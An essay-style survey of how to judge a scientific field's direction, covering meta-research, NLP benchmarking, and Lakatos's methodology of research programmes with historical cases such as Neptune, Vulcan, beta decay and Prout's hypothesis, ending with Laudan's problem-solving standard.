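# How to tell whether a scientific field is heading in the right direction, from Lakatos to studies of NLP benchmarking

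## What it means to judge the direction of a field

A scientific field is a group of researchers who work on a common subject, mostly by common methods, and who publish for one another. Funding agencies judge whole fields when they divide a budget, students when they choose a thesis topic, and researchers when they begin to suspect that their own subject is heading in the wrong direction. Since the 1960s philosophers of science have looked for general standards for judging fields. Imre Lakatos proposed one of the best known, which is to judge a line of research by whether it keeps predicting new facts. Sociologists, statisticians and working scientists have studied the same problem using citation counts, archives, surveys and repeated experiments.

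Judging a field's direction requires a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002, revised 2024) counts a change from one stage to the next as progress only if the later stage is better by some criterion. It gives the example of a traveller from Helsinki. If she only wants to get far from home, her distance from Helsinki measures her success, but if she wants to reach San Francisco, the distance still to go is what matters, and a long trip may have brought her no closer. A field can likewise produce many papers and much excitement, and move far from where it began, without getting closer to what it set out to do.

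### Four questions in one

Someone who wonders whether a field is heading in the right direction may have any of four things in mind:

1. Output: does the field keep producing results?
2. Soundness: do the results hold up when somebody checks them?
3. Goal: do the results lead to what the field says it is trying to achieve?
4. Alternatives: would another approach do better?

Output is the easiest thing to count. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, listed 435,302 items published in 1994 and 1,182,143 published in 2014, 2.7 times as many (Ioannidis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2015, *Meta-research*). This doesn't show that medical knowledge grew by the same factor, because a count leaves out the content of the papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader has to compare a paper's claims with what the community already knew to find out whether it advanced knowledge.

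A field's output can also grow while its soundness is poor. Kousta, Ferguson and Ganley (2016), in *Meta-Research*, an editorial in *PLOS Biology*, cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Only 39% of the findings replicated, and the effects were on average half their original size. Findings can fail to replicate even without fraud. Ioannidis (2018), in *Meta-research*, notes that an analyst who faces 20 either-or choices can analyse the same data in 2^20, or 1,048,576, different ways. With so many options, the analyst can get almost any result, and journals prefer striking ones.

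A field may produce sound results and still miss its goal. Angioplasty reliably opens clogged arteries, but the goal is to make patients healthier. As a hospital trainee in the early 1990s, John Ioannidis watched dozens of heart patients undergo the procedure, many of whom had arrived stable and free of symptoms. Years later, he and his colleagues pooled 11 randomized trials, with about 3,000 stable patients, that compared angioplasty with conservative medical treatment. They found no benefit except in patients with a recent heart attack, according to Stanford Medicine's *Research re-examined* (2014).

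Whether a goal deserves the effort is a separate question that depends partly on values. The Research on Research Institute's *Seize the Meta-Moment* (2026), a study of 18 countries, warns that evidence alone cannot settle what to measure or fund. Evidence can show whether results lead towards a field's announced goal, which is why the list above refers to the goal as the field states it.

The question of alternatives is the hardest, because the alternative usually never happened. Tycho Brahe, for example, proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. In *Understanding scientific progress* (2021), the philosopher Finnur Dellsén observes that astronomers who adopted this model would arguably have improved on Ptolemy's ancient system, yet made less progress than if they had adopted Kepler's. Tychonic astronomy would have looked like a success if judged only against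 its own past. Seeing the shortfall requires comparison with a rival, so a field that has stopped funding rival approaches has little to compare itself with.

The four answers can differ within a single field, so a verdict such as "the field is in good health" needs to specify which question it answers, and perhaps which topic it covers. A period of research can bring progress on one topic and regress on another, and Dellsén suggests treating overall progress as the sum across topics. Two critics who agree on every fact about a field can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about how much each topic matters.

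### What constitutes progress and what promotes it

People in a field often cite growth in its funding, staff and equipment as evidence that it is doing well. Philosophers of science distinguish between changes that *constitute* progress and changes that merely *promote* it, which helps in assessing this evidence. A change constitutes progress if it is an improvement whatever happens afterwards, and merely promotes progress if it is an improvement only because of what it later brings about or makes more likely.

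Two centuries ago, physicians blamed infectious disease on miasma, bad air from rotting matter. The germ theory replaced that view in the late nineteenth century, and this change constituted progress because people then understood disease better than before. If a government of the time had doubled the budget of its medical laboratories and bought them better microscopes, nobody would have known more about disease when the microscopes arrived. The purchase could have promoted progress, perhaps a great deal of it, but only through later discoveries.

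Promotion turns out to need a comparison. It is tempting to define it as causing later progress, but Dellsén, in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, has a counterexample. Scientists botch an experiment, repair it, run it again and learn much from it. The botched run caused the later progress. Had it gone well, though, the same scientists would have moved on sooner and learned more, so the failure did not promote progress at all. His definition therefore sets what would follow from an event against what would have happened otherwise, and weights each possible future by its chance. An event $E$ promotes progress to the extent that

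$$\sum_i \rho(D_i)\,\mathrm{Ch}(\text{if } E \text{ occurred, } D_i \text{ would follow}) \;>\; \sum_i \rho(D_i)\,\mathrm{Ch}(D_i),$$

where each $D_i$ is one possible future course of science, $\rho(D_i)$ is the amount of progress in it, and $\mathrm{Ch}$ is an objective chance. Suppose the new microscopes raise the chance of finding the cause of some disease from 20% to 30%, and let that discovery be worth 10 units of progress. Expected progress goes from 2 units to 3. The microscopes promoted progress even if the laboratory, through bad luck, finds nothing.

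Someone who praises a field for its new tools or larger budget is also claiming that the same money would have led to less if it had been spent another way or not spent at all.

*Scientific Progress and The Myth of the Constitution/Promotion Distinction* (2022), a conference paper, rejects the distinction on the basis of how scientists themselves appraise new techniques and methods. It concludes that nearly all current theories of progress are in trouble because they rely on the distinction. The objection has some force for methods, since researchers do celebrate a new technique as an achievement in its own right. Dellsén has to reply that they ultimately value it for the knowledge it makes more likely. He also accepts that one event can both constitute and promote progress, as when a discovery becomes a premise for the next. Funding is a much easier case because a budget is not a finding,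 whatever we conclude about techniques.

### Meta-research

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from meta-research, the empirical study of how researchers work. Ioannidis and colleagues define it as a discipline that aims to evaluate and improve research practices, and divide it into five areas: methods, reporting, reproducibility, evaluation and incentives. Its tools range from surveys and statistical comparisons to randomized trials of new research practices. An analysis that pools every trial of one drug is ordinary medicine, but a study of the biases in hundreds of such analyses is broad enough to count as meta-research.

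The five areas deal mostly with soundness. A researcher could work in any of them for an entire career without having to decide whether the field under study had a sensible goal, or whether a different approach would have reached that goal faster.

The name "meta-research" took hold between 2014 and 2016. In the spring of 2014 Stanford opened the Meta-Research Innovation Center, METRICS, with a $6 million grant for "research about research" (Newby, 2014, *Stanford launches center to strengthen quality of scientific research worldwide*). That autumn its co-director Steven Goodman told Stanford Medicine that meta-research was "not a recognized field, in a sense", since it had no departments. A year later he, Ioannidis and other scientists described it in print as an evolving discipline, and in January 2016 the editors of *PLOS Biology* opened the journal's research section to it.

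Whether meta-research is a discipline even now depends on how much weight one gives to departments and degrees. In *Meta-research as discipline, field, or spectrum*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, Derrick, Nuseibeh and colleagues say that it is a field but not yet a discipline, and some of their contributors had to ask what the word meant. Derrick and colleagues prefer "meta-research" to "metascience", a near-synonym they associate with a narrower, more statistical tradition.

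The activity is much older than either label. In *Eighteen ways of looking at metascience*, Wilsdon, Coburn and Lee (2026) trace the first journal devoted to the study of science to Poland in 1918. Their search for communities that identify with the metascience label found about 59,000 publications. They also built a map of 476,154 publications by expanding outward from papers nominated by teams in 18 countries. However, 86 of the map's 131 topics contain none of the nominated papers, so the larger figure depends heavily on how far the map is allowed to expand. Governments have recently adopted the label too. The US National Science Foundation opened an Office of Metascience in September 2026, and Zhang (2026) reported some scepticism from researchers in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*.

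### The terms of benchmarking

Some fields measure progress with scores, and their vocabulary is easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose a group of researchers wants computer programs that can tell whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. They collect 11,000 sentences and pay people to label each one. They publish 10,000 of these with their labels as training data, from which other researchers' programs learn, and hold back the remaining 1,000 as test data.

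Two teams submit systems. System A labels 870 of the 1,000 test sentences correctly, an accuracy of 87.0%, and System B labels 884 correctly, or 88.4%. The organisers publish both scores online in a ranking called a leaderboard, with the best at the top. System B's score is now the state of the art (SOTA), meaning the best published so far. The task, data and scoring rule together are called a benchmark.

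Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count the leaderboard as part of the benchmark and explain why the test sentences must stay out of training. A program that stored the 10,000 training sentences with their labels would label all of them correctly but might fail on new ones. The organisers want to estimate accuracy on new sentences, and the test score lets them do so if the test data played no part in building the system, if the test sentences are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and if there are enough of them.

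With 1,000 test sentences, the random choice of sentences typically moves a score near 88% by about one percentage point. Whether system B's lead of 14 sentences over system A is more than chance depends on how often the two systems disagree. If they differ on exactly 14 sentences and B is right about all of them, the lead is very unlikely to be chance. If they differ on 200, with B right on 107 and A right on 93, two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in three.

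All four questions apply to this small case. The new record is output. It is sound if B would still lead on a fresh set of sentences. If the researchers' goal was to build programs that recognise opinions in general, they need evidence that performance on film reviews is a fair measure of that ability, which is the problem of construct validity. And a quite different method that scored 80% this year might overtake both systems in five years if someone kept funding it.

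In the MNIST benchmark, which dates from 1998, the task is to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in small grey images. Researchers tested new techniques on it for some years, until methods reached about 99.87% accuracy and they came to regard it as solved. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a discipline in which researchers accept a new method largely because it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

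### Why language technology is a good case

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, for instance to translate, answer questions or transcribe speech. It is a useful case because so much of its record is public and numerical. From 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA funded speech recognition benchmarks, which the national standards institute NIST coordinated, and the TREC workshops have set tasks in document search since 1992. Ruder (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, compares older tests with newer ones. Systems took more than 15 years to pass the human score on Switchboard, a test of transcribing telephone conversations, but only about one year on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that appeared in 2018. Few other fields can chart their progress this way, so lessons from NLP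 may not carry over to, say, ecology or history. NLP researchers have also questioned their own methods in print for decades. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on how researchers evaluate language systems and sorted the complaints into 22 recurring concerns. They did not try to collect every such paper, but they found that many of the objections now raised against tests of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, repeat points that NLP researchers had already made.

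## Lakatos's test of a research programme

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian philosopher who fled to Britain after the Soviet Union crushed the 1956 uprising and made his name at the London School of Economics. He wanted a standard for judging science that did not depend on how many people supported a theory. Lakatos (1970) argued in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that if people can judge a theory only by "the number, faith and vocal energy of its supporters", then truth lies in power, in the social sciences and politics even more than in physics.

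Neither of the two best-known accounts of science at the time gave Lakatos such a standard. Karl Popper, in whose department he worked, held that honest scientists say in advance which observation would make them give up a theory, and abandon the theory if that observation is made. The historian Thomas Kuhn answered that scientists hardly ever do this. They work within a paradigm, a set of shared achievements and rules that guides a field's ordinary work, and when an experiment contradicts the paradigm, they suspect that the experimenter made a mistake. Occasionally there is a crisis, and most of the field moves to a new paradigm. Lakatos thought that Kuhn had described scientists' stubbornness correctly but had left no rational grounds for preferring the new paradigm to the old, so he set out to show when the stubbornness is reasonable.

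### Why a failed prediction settles so little

Lakatos explains the difficulty with an invented story. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a small, newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. Instead of rejecting Newton's laws, the physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one, works out where it must be, and asks an astronomer to look. The unseen planet would be too faint for any existing telescope, so the astronomer wins a grant and spends three years building a bigger one. When he finds nothing, the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud is, and asks for a satellite to look for it. The satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Eventually, either somebody proposes yet another hypothesis or everyone forgets the matter.

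At no point does logic force the physicist to drop Newton. Let $H$ be the theory, $A$ the auxiliary hypotheses that he needs to get a prediction out of it, and $O$ the predicted observation. Then

$$(H \wedge A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(H \wedge A).$$

The failure shows that $H$ or some part of $A$ is false, but not which. Here $A$ includes the premise that nothing else is acting on the planet, and nobody can check the whole universe for other influences.

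Lakatos distinguishes dogmatic, naive and sophisticated falsificationism. Dogmatic falsificationists hold that theories are guesses but facts are certain, so a fact can conclusively disprove a theory. Lakatos objects that facts depend on theories too. Galileo's reports of mountains on the moon relied on the optics of his telescope, which his contemporaries disputed. Lakatos adds that an observation report is a statement, and only other statements can prove a statement. The dogmatic rule would also, absurdly, exclude Newton's theory from science because it forbids no particular observation on its own, while treating "all swans are white" as exemplary science because a single bird can refute it.

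Naive falsificationists admit all this and settle the matter by convention. They agree to treat certain reports as facts, to take for granted the theory behind their instruments, and to follow rules for when statistical evidence counts against a probabilistic theory, as in the significance tests developed by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. At some point they also agree that no outside influence is at work. If a prediction then fails, they reject the theory for good, even though it may still be true.

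Lakatos admired the boldness of this position but thought it reckless. It also conflicts with much of the history of science. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory. Copernicus's followers had the same problem from the start. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that nobody detected this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published. By the naive rule, some of the most successful scientists in history behaved irrationally, so Lakatos concluded that the rule was at fault.

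### Falsification needs a rival

Sophisticated falsificationism, the version Lakatos defends, brings a competitor into every test. A theory $T'$ falsifies a theory $T$ if and only if:

1. $T'$ predicts novel facts, meaning facts that are improbable in the light of $T$ or that $T$ forbids.
2. $T'$ explains everything that $T$ successfully explained, within the limits of observational error.
3. Observation has confirmed some of the novel facts.

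Einstein's theory of gravitation did this to Newton's. It recovered Newton's successes and explained some of the known anomalies. It also predicted that light bends near large masses more than anyone had reason to expect, and astronomers confirmed the bending during eclipses. Einstein's theory had anomalies too, so a failed test was not enough to distinguish the two. Lakatos writes that "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and until then he counts a contrary result only as an anomaly.

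Scientists keep adjusting their theories, so Lakatos judges a series of theories $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$. Each new theory adds or changes auxiliary hypotheses to deal with some anomaly and keeps the successes of the one before.

- A series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact.
- It is *empirically progressive* if, in addition, observation confirms some of those predictions.
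- It is *progressive* if it is both, and *degenerating* if it is not.

Lakatos then relaxes the empirical requirement. Every step must still predict something new, but observations need to confirm a prediction only now and then.

Lakatos's test depends on what counts as a novel fact. If someone sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and then finds a second white swan, Lakatos does not count that as progress, because it is more of the same. In a field that works with benchmarks, it is not obvious whether a new state-of-the-art result, which everybody expected sooner or later, counts as a novel fact.

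A small case from atomic physics shows what a degenerating step looks like. Niels Bohr's early quantum theory predicted the light that a rotating two-atom molecule gives off. The frequencies should be proportional to

$$(m+1)^2 - m^2 = 2m+1, \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

that is, to 1, 3, 5 and so on. Measurement contradicted this. Bohr's followers replaced $m^2$ with $m(m+1)$, which turns the expression into

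$$(m+1)(m+2) - m(m+1) = 2(m+1),$$

or 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the formula now fitted. But they had chosen the replacement because it fitted, and nothing in the theory called for it. The rival programme of wave mechanics, which began in 1924, later yielded the term $m(m+1)$ from its own principles.

Lakatos admits that the definitions have a loophole. A physicist could add to Newton's laws an unrelated hypothesis about the migration of storks. If the hypothesis predicted a novel fact and observation confirmed it, the enlarged theory would count as progress in physics. Lakatos can exclude such cases only by requiring that the theories in a series belong together, which is why he ultimately judges research programmes.

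### Hard core and protective belt

The theories in a research programme share a *hard core*, which its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds it, such as those about the number of the planets, their masses, and the refraction of light in the atmosphere. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that researchers must not blame the core when a prediction fails, but change the belt instead.

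The *positive heuristic* is a plan, partly worked out in advance, for developing the belt. Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law rules out a fixed sun, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first ignoring their pull on one another, and turned the points into solid balls. The mathematics of solid balls delayed his *Principia* by more than ten years. Later he let the balls spin, allowed the planets to attract each other, and gave them bulges. He needed no anomaly to prompt most of these changes, because he knew that his early models were false and had a fair idea of how he would replace them. In Lakatos's view, good theorists can ignore many anomalies for years because they are following a plan and expect to deal with them in due course.

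According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought all this was his own view in other words. But for Lakatos, a programme rarely has a field to itself, and never for long. He describes Kuhn's normal science as a programme that has achieved a monopoly, and thinks that the sooner competition starts, the better. He also judges whether the core deserves its protection by what the programme predicts, regardless of how its members feel about it.

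### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes from nineteenth-century astronomy match the invented story closely, with real planets and opposite endings.

By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from where Newton's theory put it, roughly a fifteenth of the moon's apparent width. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the hard core, Newton's laws, and independently changed the belt by adding an eighth planet whose pull would account for the error. Each calculated where the planet had to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin pointed his telescope at the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within an hour, less than one degree from that position.

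In Lakatos's terms, $T_1$ was Newton's laws with seven planets and $T_2$ was Newton's laws with eight. The step to $T_2$ was theoretically progressive because $T_2$ predicted a planet in a particular patch of sky where $T_1$ had none. It became empirically progressive when Galle found the planet there, which turned an anomaly into a success for the programme. Le Verrier had some luck. He put the planet at about 36 times the earth's distance from the sun, when the true figure is 30, but his orbit happened to give nearly the right direction in 1846.

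In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the sun, the perihelion, moves slowly forward, and the pull of the known planets left 38 arcseconds per century of this motion unexplained. Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43, a rate at which the orbit would take about three million years to turn once. Le Verrier proposed that one or more small bodies inside Mercury's orbit caused the extra motion. A country doctor reported that he had seen one cross the sun, and astronomers named the new planet Vulcan. Several later sightings proved false. Vulcan did not cross the sun when it should have, and photographs taken during eclipses early in the twentieth century showed nothing bright enough to be a body of the required mass.

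Proposing Vulcan, like proposing Neptune, kept the core, added a planet to the belt and produced a definite prediction. Someone applying Lakatos's definitions in 1859 would have had to judge the two proposals equally progressive in theory and, with Neptune's discovery in mind, would probably have expected Vulcan to be found. The proposals differed only in the outcome of the searches, since astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan. One astronomer, Asaph Hall, did challenge the core. In 1894 he pointed out that Mercury's orbit could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen that number to fit the orbit, and studies of the moon's motion soon ruled it out.

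In November 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from his new theory. Most physicists saw this as a great success, but under Lakatos's first definition it earned no credit, because the fact had been known for decades. Lakatos accepted a revision by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not designed to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an improvement, though some readers may suspect that the revision is itself ad hoc.

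A drawback of Zahar's repair is that a judge needs to know what scientists had in mind while they were building their theory, and Einstein had Mercury in mind. He told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain its perihelion, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory on it and got 18 arcseconds. A defender of Zahar can reply that Einstein never adjusted a quantity in his equations to match the observed 43 arcseconds. That is a good reason to be impressed, but not quite the one Zahar gives.

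### Beta decay

If an anomaly becomes a refutation only when there is a rival, the status of an experiment can change long after it takes place. Lakatos's best example is beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Each nucleus of a given kind loses the same amount of energy, so the electrons should all have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that their energies varied over a continuous range.

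Beta decay was at first a routine puzzle. In 1922 Lise Meitner and Charles Ellis offered competing explanations, both within ordinary atomic physics. Experiments supported Ellis, but Meitner challenged the result, and further experiments overturned one of his key assumptions. Lakatos calls the dispute a draw. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average, so that a single process may gain or lose energy. Experiments immediately contradicted their theory, but Bohr went on believing that physicists would have to abandon the conservation law, and beta decay began to look like the evidence that would refute it.

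In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli tried to save the law of energy conservation by suggesting, in a joking letter to a conference, that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carries off the missing energy. This implied that the electrons' energies have a sharp upper limit, and an experiment by one of Ellis's students supported this in 1934. Pauli's idea had now predicted a novel fact and so passed Lakatos's test. Yet most leading physicists of those years thought that energy conservation failed inside the nucleus, and Meitner, who had resisted this view, had admitted defeat in 1933. Enrico Fermi built a theory around the neutrino in 1933–34, but at first it predicted nothing new, and the best available data contradicted it.

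Opinion shifted again in 1936, when an experiment by Robert Shankland seemed to revive the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater. Paul Dirac welcomed the result and mocked the neutrino. Bohr's institute repeated the experiment and rejected Shankland's result, and Bohr endorsed conservation and the neutrino. Lakatos considers this endorsement premature, since Fermi's programme still showed no serious sign of progress. He also doubts whether it was progressive between 1936 and 1950, and adds that the verdict after 1950 is "still not crystal clear". Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in 1956, fourteen years before he published that remark.

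Physicists hesitated for years before choosing the neutrino, and someone applying Lakatos's criterion would have hesitated too. Later accounts understated this. Lakatos quotes a popular article according to which physicists chose the neutrino "after only the briefest vacillation".

### Mature and immature science

Lakatos requires more of a research programme than successful predictions. Mature science has a positive heuristic, so its members know in outline, before anomalies arrive, which auxiliary theories they will need. In what he calls immature science, a "patched up pattern of trial and error", scientists can rescue a failed guess with a new assumption, and even get a new prediction right, without any idea that connects one rescue with the next.

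Lakatos distinguishes three grades of ad hoc hypothesis. The worst kind predicts nothing new. A somewhat better kind makes new predictions that all fail, as happened to Bohr, Kramers and Slater. The mildest kind predicts something new and may succeed, but does not grow out of any programme. Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900 was initially of this kind, and he immediately began looking for its physical meaning.

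Lakatos thought that much of the social psychology of his day never got beyond the mildest kind. In a footnote he wonders whether statistical techniques in the social sciences serve mainly as "a machinery for producing phoney corroborations" and so create a semblance of progress where there is only more "pseudo-intellectual garbage". He took the argument from papers by the psychologists Paul Meehl (1967) and David Lykken (1968). Meehl observed that better experiments make a theory's tests harder to pass in physics and easier to pass in psychology.

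The reason is that a physical theory may predict a number, such as 43 arcseconds, so more precise measurement makes a wrong prediction easier to detect. A psychological theory often predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and two groups of people almost always differ a little. Suppose the real difference is a twentieth of a standard deviation, which for adult height would be three or four millimetres. A conventional test has about a 5% chance of detecting this difference in the right direction with 100 people in each group, and about a 94% chance with 10,000. A theorist who predicted the higher-scoring group by tossing a coin would therefore "confirm" the theory nearly half the time in a large enough study.

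In the footnote, Lakatos judges a whole area of research harshly and offers no survey to support the judgement. The statistical point holds without a survey, and it also shows that researchers can technically meet his criterion, by steadily making new predictions that are confirmed, while learning very little.

Lakatos was just as hard on Marxism and Freud's psychoanalysis, for the opposite fault. Both have a unifying idea, but their followers devise each auxiliary theory only after the event it explains. "What novel fact has Marxism predicted since, say, 1917?" he asks. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before he became a prisoner of the regime, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science. He may have been right about Marxism, but by his own standard this verdict is poor evidence for his criterion,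 because he built the criterion to deliver it.

Lakatos had a related test for work that makes no empirical predictions. In a 1968 paper he examined the logician Rudolf Carnap's attempt to calculate how strongly evidence supports a theory. Carnap and his followers solved one sub-problem after another, each of which raised more, and the work looked busy and successful. But they had started by asking how facts support scientific theories, and they ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos did not mind researchers changing their problem if the new one was more interesting, but he counted a programme as degenerating when its members ended up solving only problems they had created themselves. This test comes close to asking whether a field is still heading for its goal, which the definitions based on novel facts do not cover. The philosopher Larry Laudan went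 on to build a rival standard based on solving problems.

Even in empirical science, a research programme can predict novel facts without reaching the truth, which Lakatos regarded as the aim of science. He told Popper that something had to connect the two, and suggested a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that theories that pass risky tests are more likely to be near the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos's own account needs the same principle, which he never proved.

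### How long to wait

The definitions set no time limit. A programme needs to succeed only now and then, and a degenerating one may recover. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who argued that science has no fixed method, asked, "Why not wait a bit longer?" Branahl (2024) starts from this question in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* and concedes that no single number of years would work for every programme.

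In chemistry, William Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights seems to have been worth pursuing despite a long wait for supporting evidence. In 1815 Prout, a physician, proposed that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and in 1860, after years of careful measurement, Jean Stas declared the idea to be without foundation. Half a century later, after 1910, physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37, in proportions of about three to one, which averages 35.5. Chemists who gave up the idea when Stas did had therefore abandoned it too early.

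Lakatos concludes that there was never any rational reason to abandon Prout's programme. Prout's followers kept the question alive, but the solution came from research on radioactivity, and Lakatos admits that they never thought of separating the mixture by physical means. He also deliberately told such episodes as they ought to have gone and put the facts in the notes, including that Prout himself denied there was any anomaly and believed that chlorine weighed exactly 36. Episodes told this way illustrate the criterion well but are a weak test of it.

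Feyerabend argued that the missing time limit creates a dilemma. If the criterion requires scientists to leave degenerating programmes and funders to stop paying for them, they will abandon some that would have recovered, which is the objection Lakatos raised against Popper. If it requires no action, it hardly differs from having no rules. Feyerabend compared such a criterion to a police force that may describe people as criminals but may never arrest them.

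Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. Scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they publicly admit which of its predictions failed and where it made none. This rule is not empty, since people in a failing programme are often slow to admit that it is failing. An appraisal can also be overturned. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged one side of the debate over IQ differences to be degenerating, but thirteen years later new evidence put that side ahead.

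Lakatos did not keep appraisal separate from advice for long. In a 1971 paper, he wrote that journal editors should refuse to publish people who cling to a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Such researchers would still be free to continue, but that freedom is little comfort without publications or grants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain cheerful threats to demolish him but no worked-out answer to the dilemma. Alan Musgrave, a former colleague of Lakatos who co-wrote the entry, tried to construct an answer on his behalf in 1976, but the entry still describes the problem as open.

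A partial way out is to address the advice to a whole community. In a footnote, Lakatos says there is something to be said for at least some people sticking to an old programme until it is exhausted. Suppose ten groups are working on a problem, and they have a 72% chance of solving it if they all follow the progressive programme. If only eight do, those eight have a 70% chance, and the other two have a 20% chance working on the degenerating programme. If the two efforts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.76$, so it is better to split the groups even though everyone agrees which programme is stronger. But this calculation needs an estimate of the 20%, which a record of past predictions does not supply. So although Lakatos's criterion can rank the programmes, it is not enough to decide whether the weaker one should get two groups or none.

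### Stagnant programmes

Some programmes produce neither successes nor failures, because nobody can carry out the experiments. Lakatos's definitions make such a programme degenerating as soon as people lose patience with it. Branahl thinks this is unfair to parts of modern physics and proposes a third, neutral state. Lakatos himself seems to have applied the word "stagnating" to a programme only once, as a synonym for degenerating. For Branahl a stagnant programme is one that nobody can evaluate at present, and it has to meet four criteria:

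1. Its members no longer find the wait for empirical success normal, and see it as a problem.
2. No rival programme is making progress on the same questions.
3. The obstacle lies outside the programme, for instance in the cost or technical limits of experiments, and does not come from bad theory or an ill-posed question.
4. The questions matter too much to the discipline for people to drop them.

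His main example is the search for particles beyond the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reaches energies of about $10^4$ GeV. Theories that unify three of the fundamental forces place their new particles near $10^{15}$ GeV, a hundred billion times higher. A planned successor, costing some 20 billion dollars, might reach $10^5$ GeV in about forty years. Branahl argues that the right theory may already exist but that nobody can test it. He does, however, describe branches of the field as degenerating where accelerators have searched the relevant range and found nothing, as with many versions of the theory called supersymmetry. He also counts attempts at a quantum theory of gravity as stagnant, and loosens the second criterion for them because string theory and loop quantum gravity compete but face the same barrier.

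The proposal rests on a real difference. Vulcan failed because astronomers looked for it and did not find it, whereas nobody has been able to look near $10^{15}$ GeV. The difficulty is who decides that the obstacle is external, since members of a degenerating programme usually believe that they need only a better instrument, as the physicist in Lakatos's story did each time he asked for another satellite. Branahl maintains that his criteria exclude such programmes, but the third requires a judgement about the theory's soundness that, by his own account, nobody can yet make.

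Branahl's fourth criterion fits Lakatos's test even less well. It counts strong social support, funding and many active young researchers as signs of scientific value, whereas Lakatos devised his test so that such support would not decide that value. The second criterion has a similar weakness, since a programme may lack rivals only because it has absorbed most of the money in its field.

Branahl wants the diagnosis to encourage researchers to carry on, knowing that their methods are sound. He suggests that those who would pay for the next collider "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of movement. But movement in that part of physics is unlikely without a new collider.

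## Other standards of progress

Lakatos's test judges theories by whether they predict new facts, but scientists also do worthwhile work that predicts nothing, such as explaining known facts, removing contradictions, and discovering phenomena by accident. Other philosophers have therefore proposed judging a field by the problems it has solved, how close its theories are to the truth, how much knowledge or understanding it has gained, or whether it has found useful new ways of working.

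### Solved problems

Kuhn thought that a field progresses when its members get better at solving problems, whether or not their theories are true. In his view, researchers have solved a problem when their solution is similar enough to one that the field already treats as a model. A new paradigm keeps most of the old one's ability to solve problems, but some problems drop out because they no longer make sense. Philosophers call these cases Kuhn losses.

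Larry Laudan developed the idea into a detailed standard in 1977. He held that a theory solves a problem if an approximate statement of the problem follows from the theory. Empirical problems are questions about the world, such as why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which Bohr's theory of the atom answered and Ernest Rutherford's did not. Conceptual problems are faults in the theories themselves, such as a contradiction within a theory or a conflict with another theory or rule of method that the field accepts. According to Dellsén, Laudan held that removing an important conceptual problem can be as progressive as solving an empirical one.

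Laudan then weighs the two kinds against each other. If $w$ is the importance of each problem, the effectiveness of a theory $T$ is roughly

$$\sum_{\text{solved empirical}} w \;-\; \sum_{\text{anomalies}} w \;-\; \sum_{\text{conceptual}} w.$$

For Laudan, an anomaly is a problem that a theory fails to solve but a rival solves, so he, like Lakatos, counts a failure against a theory only once a rival has done better. Unlike Lakatos, he doesn't require a theory to predict novel facts. Einstein's explanation of the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession earned no credit under Lakatos's first definition, but Laudan counts it as a solved problem.

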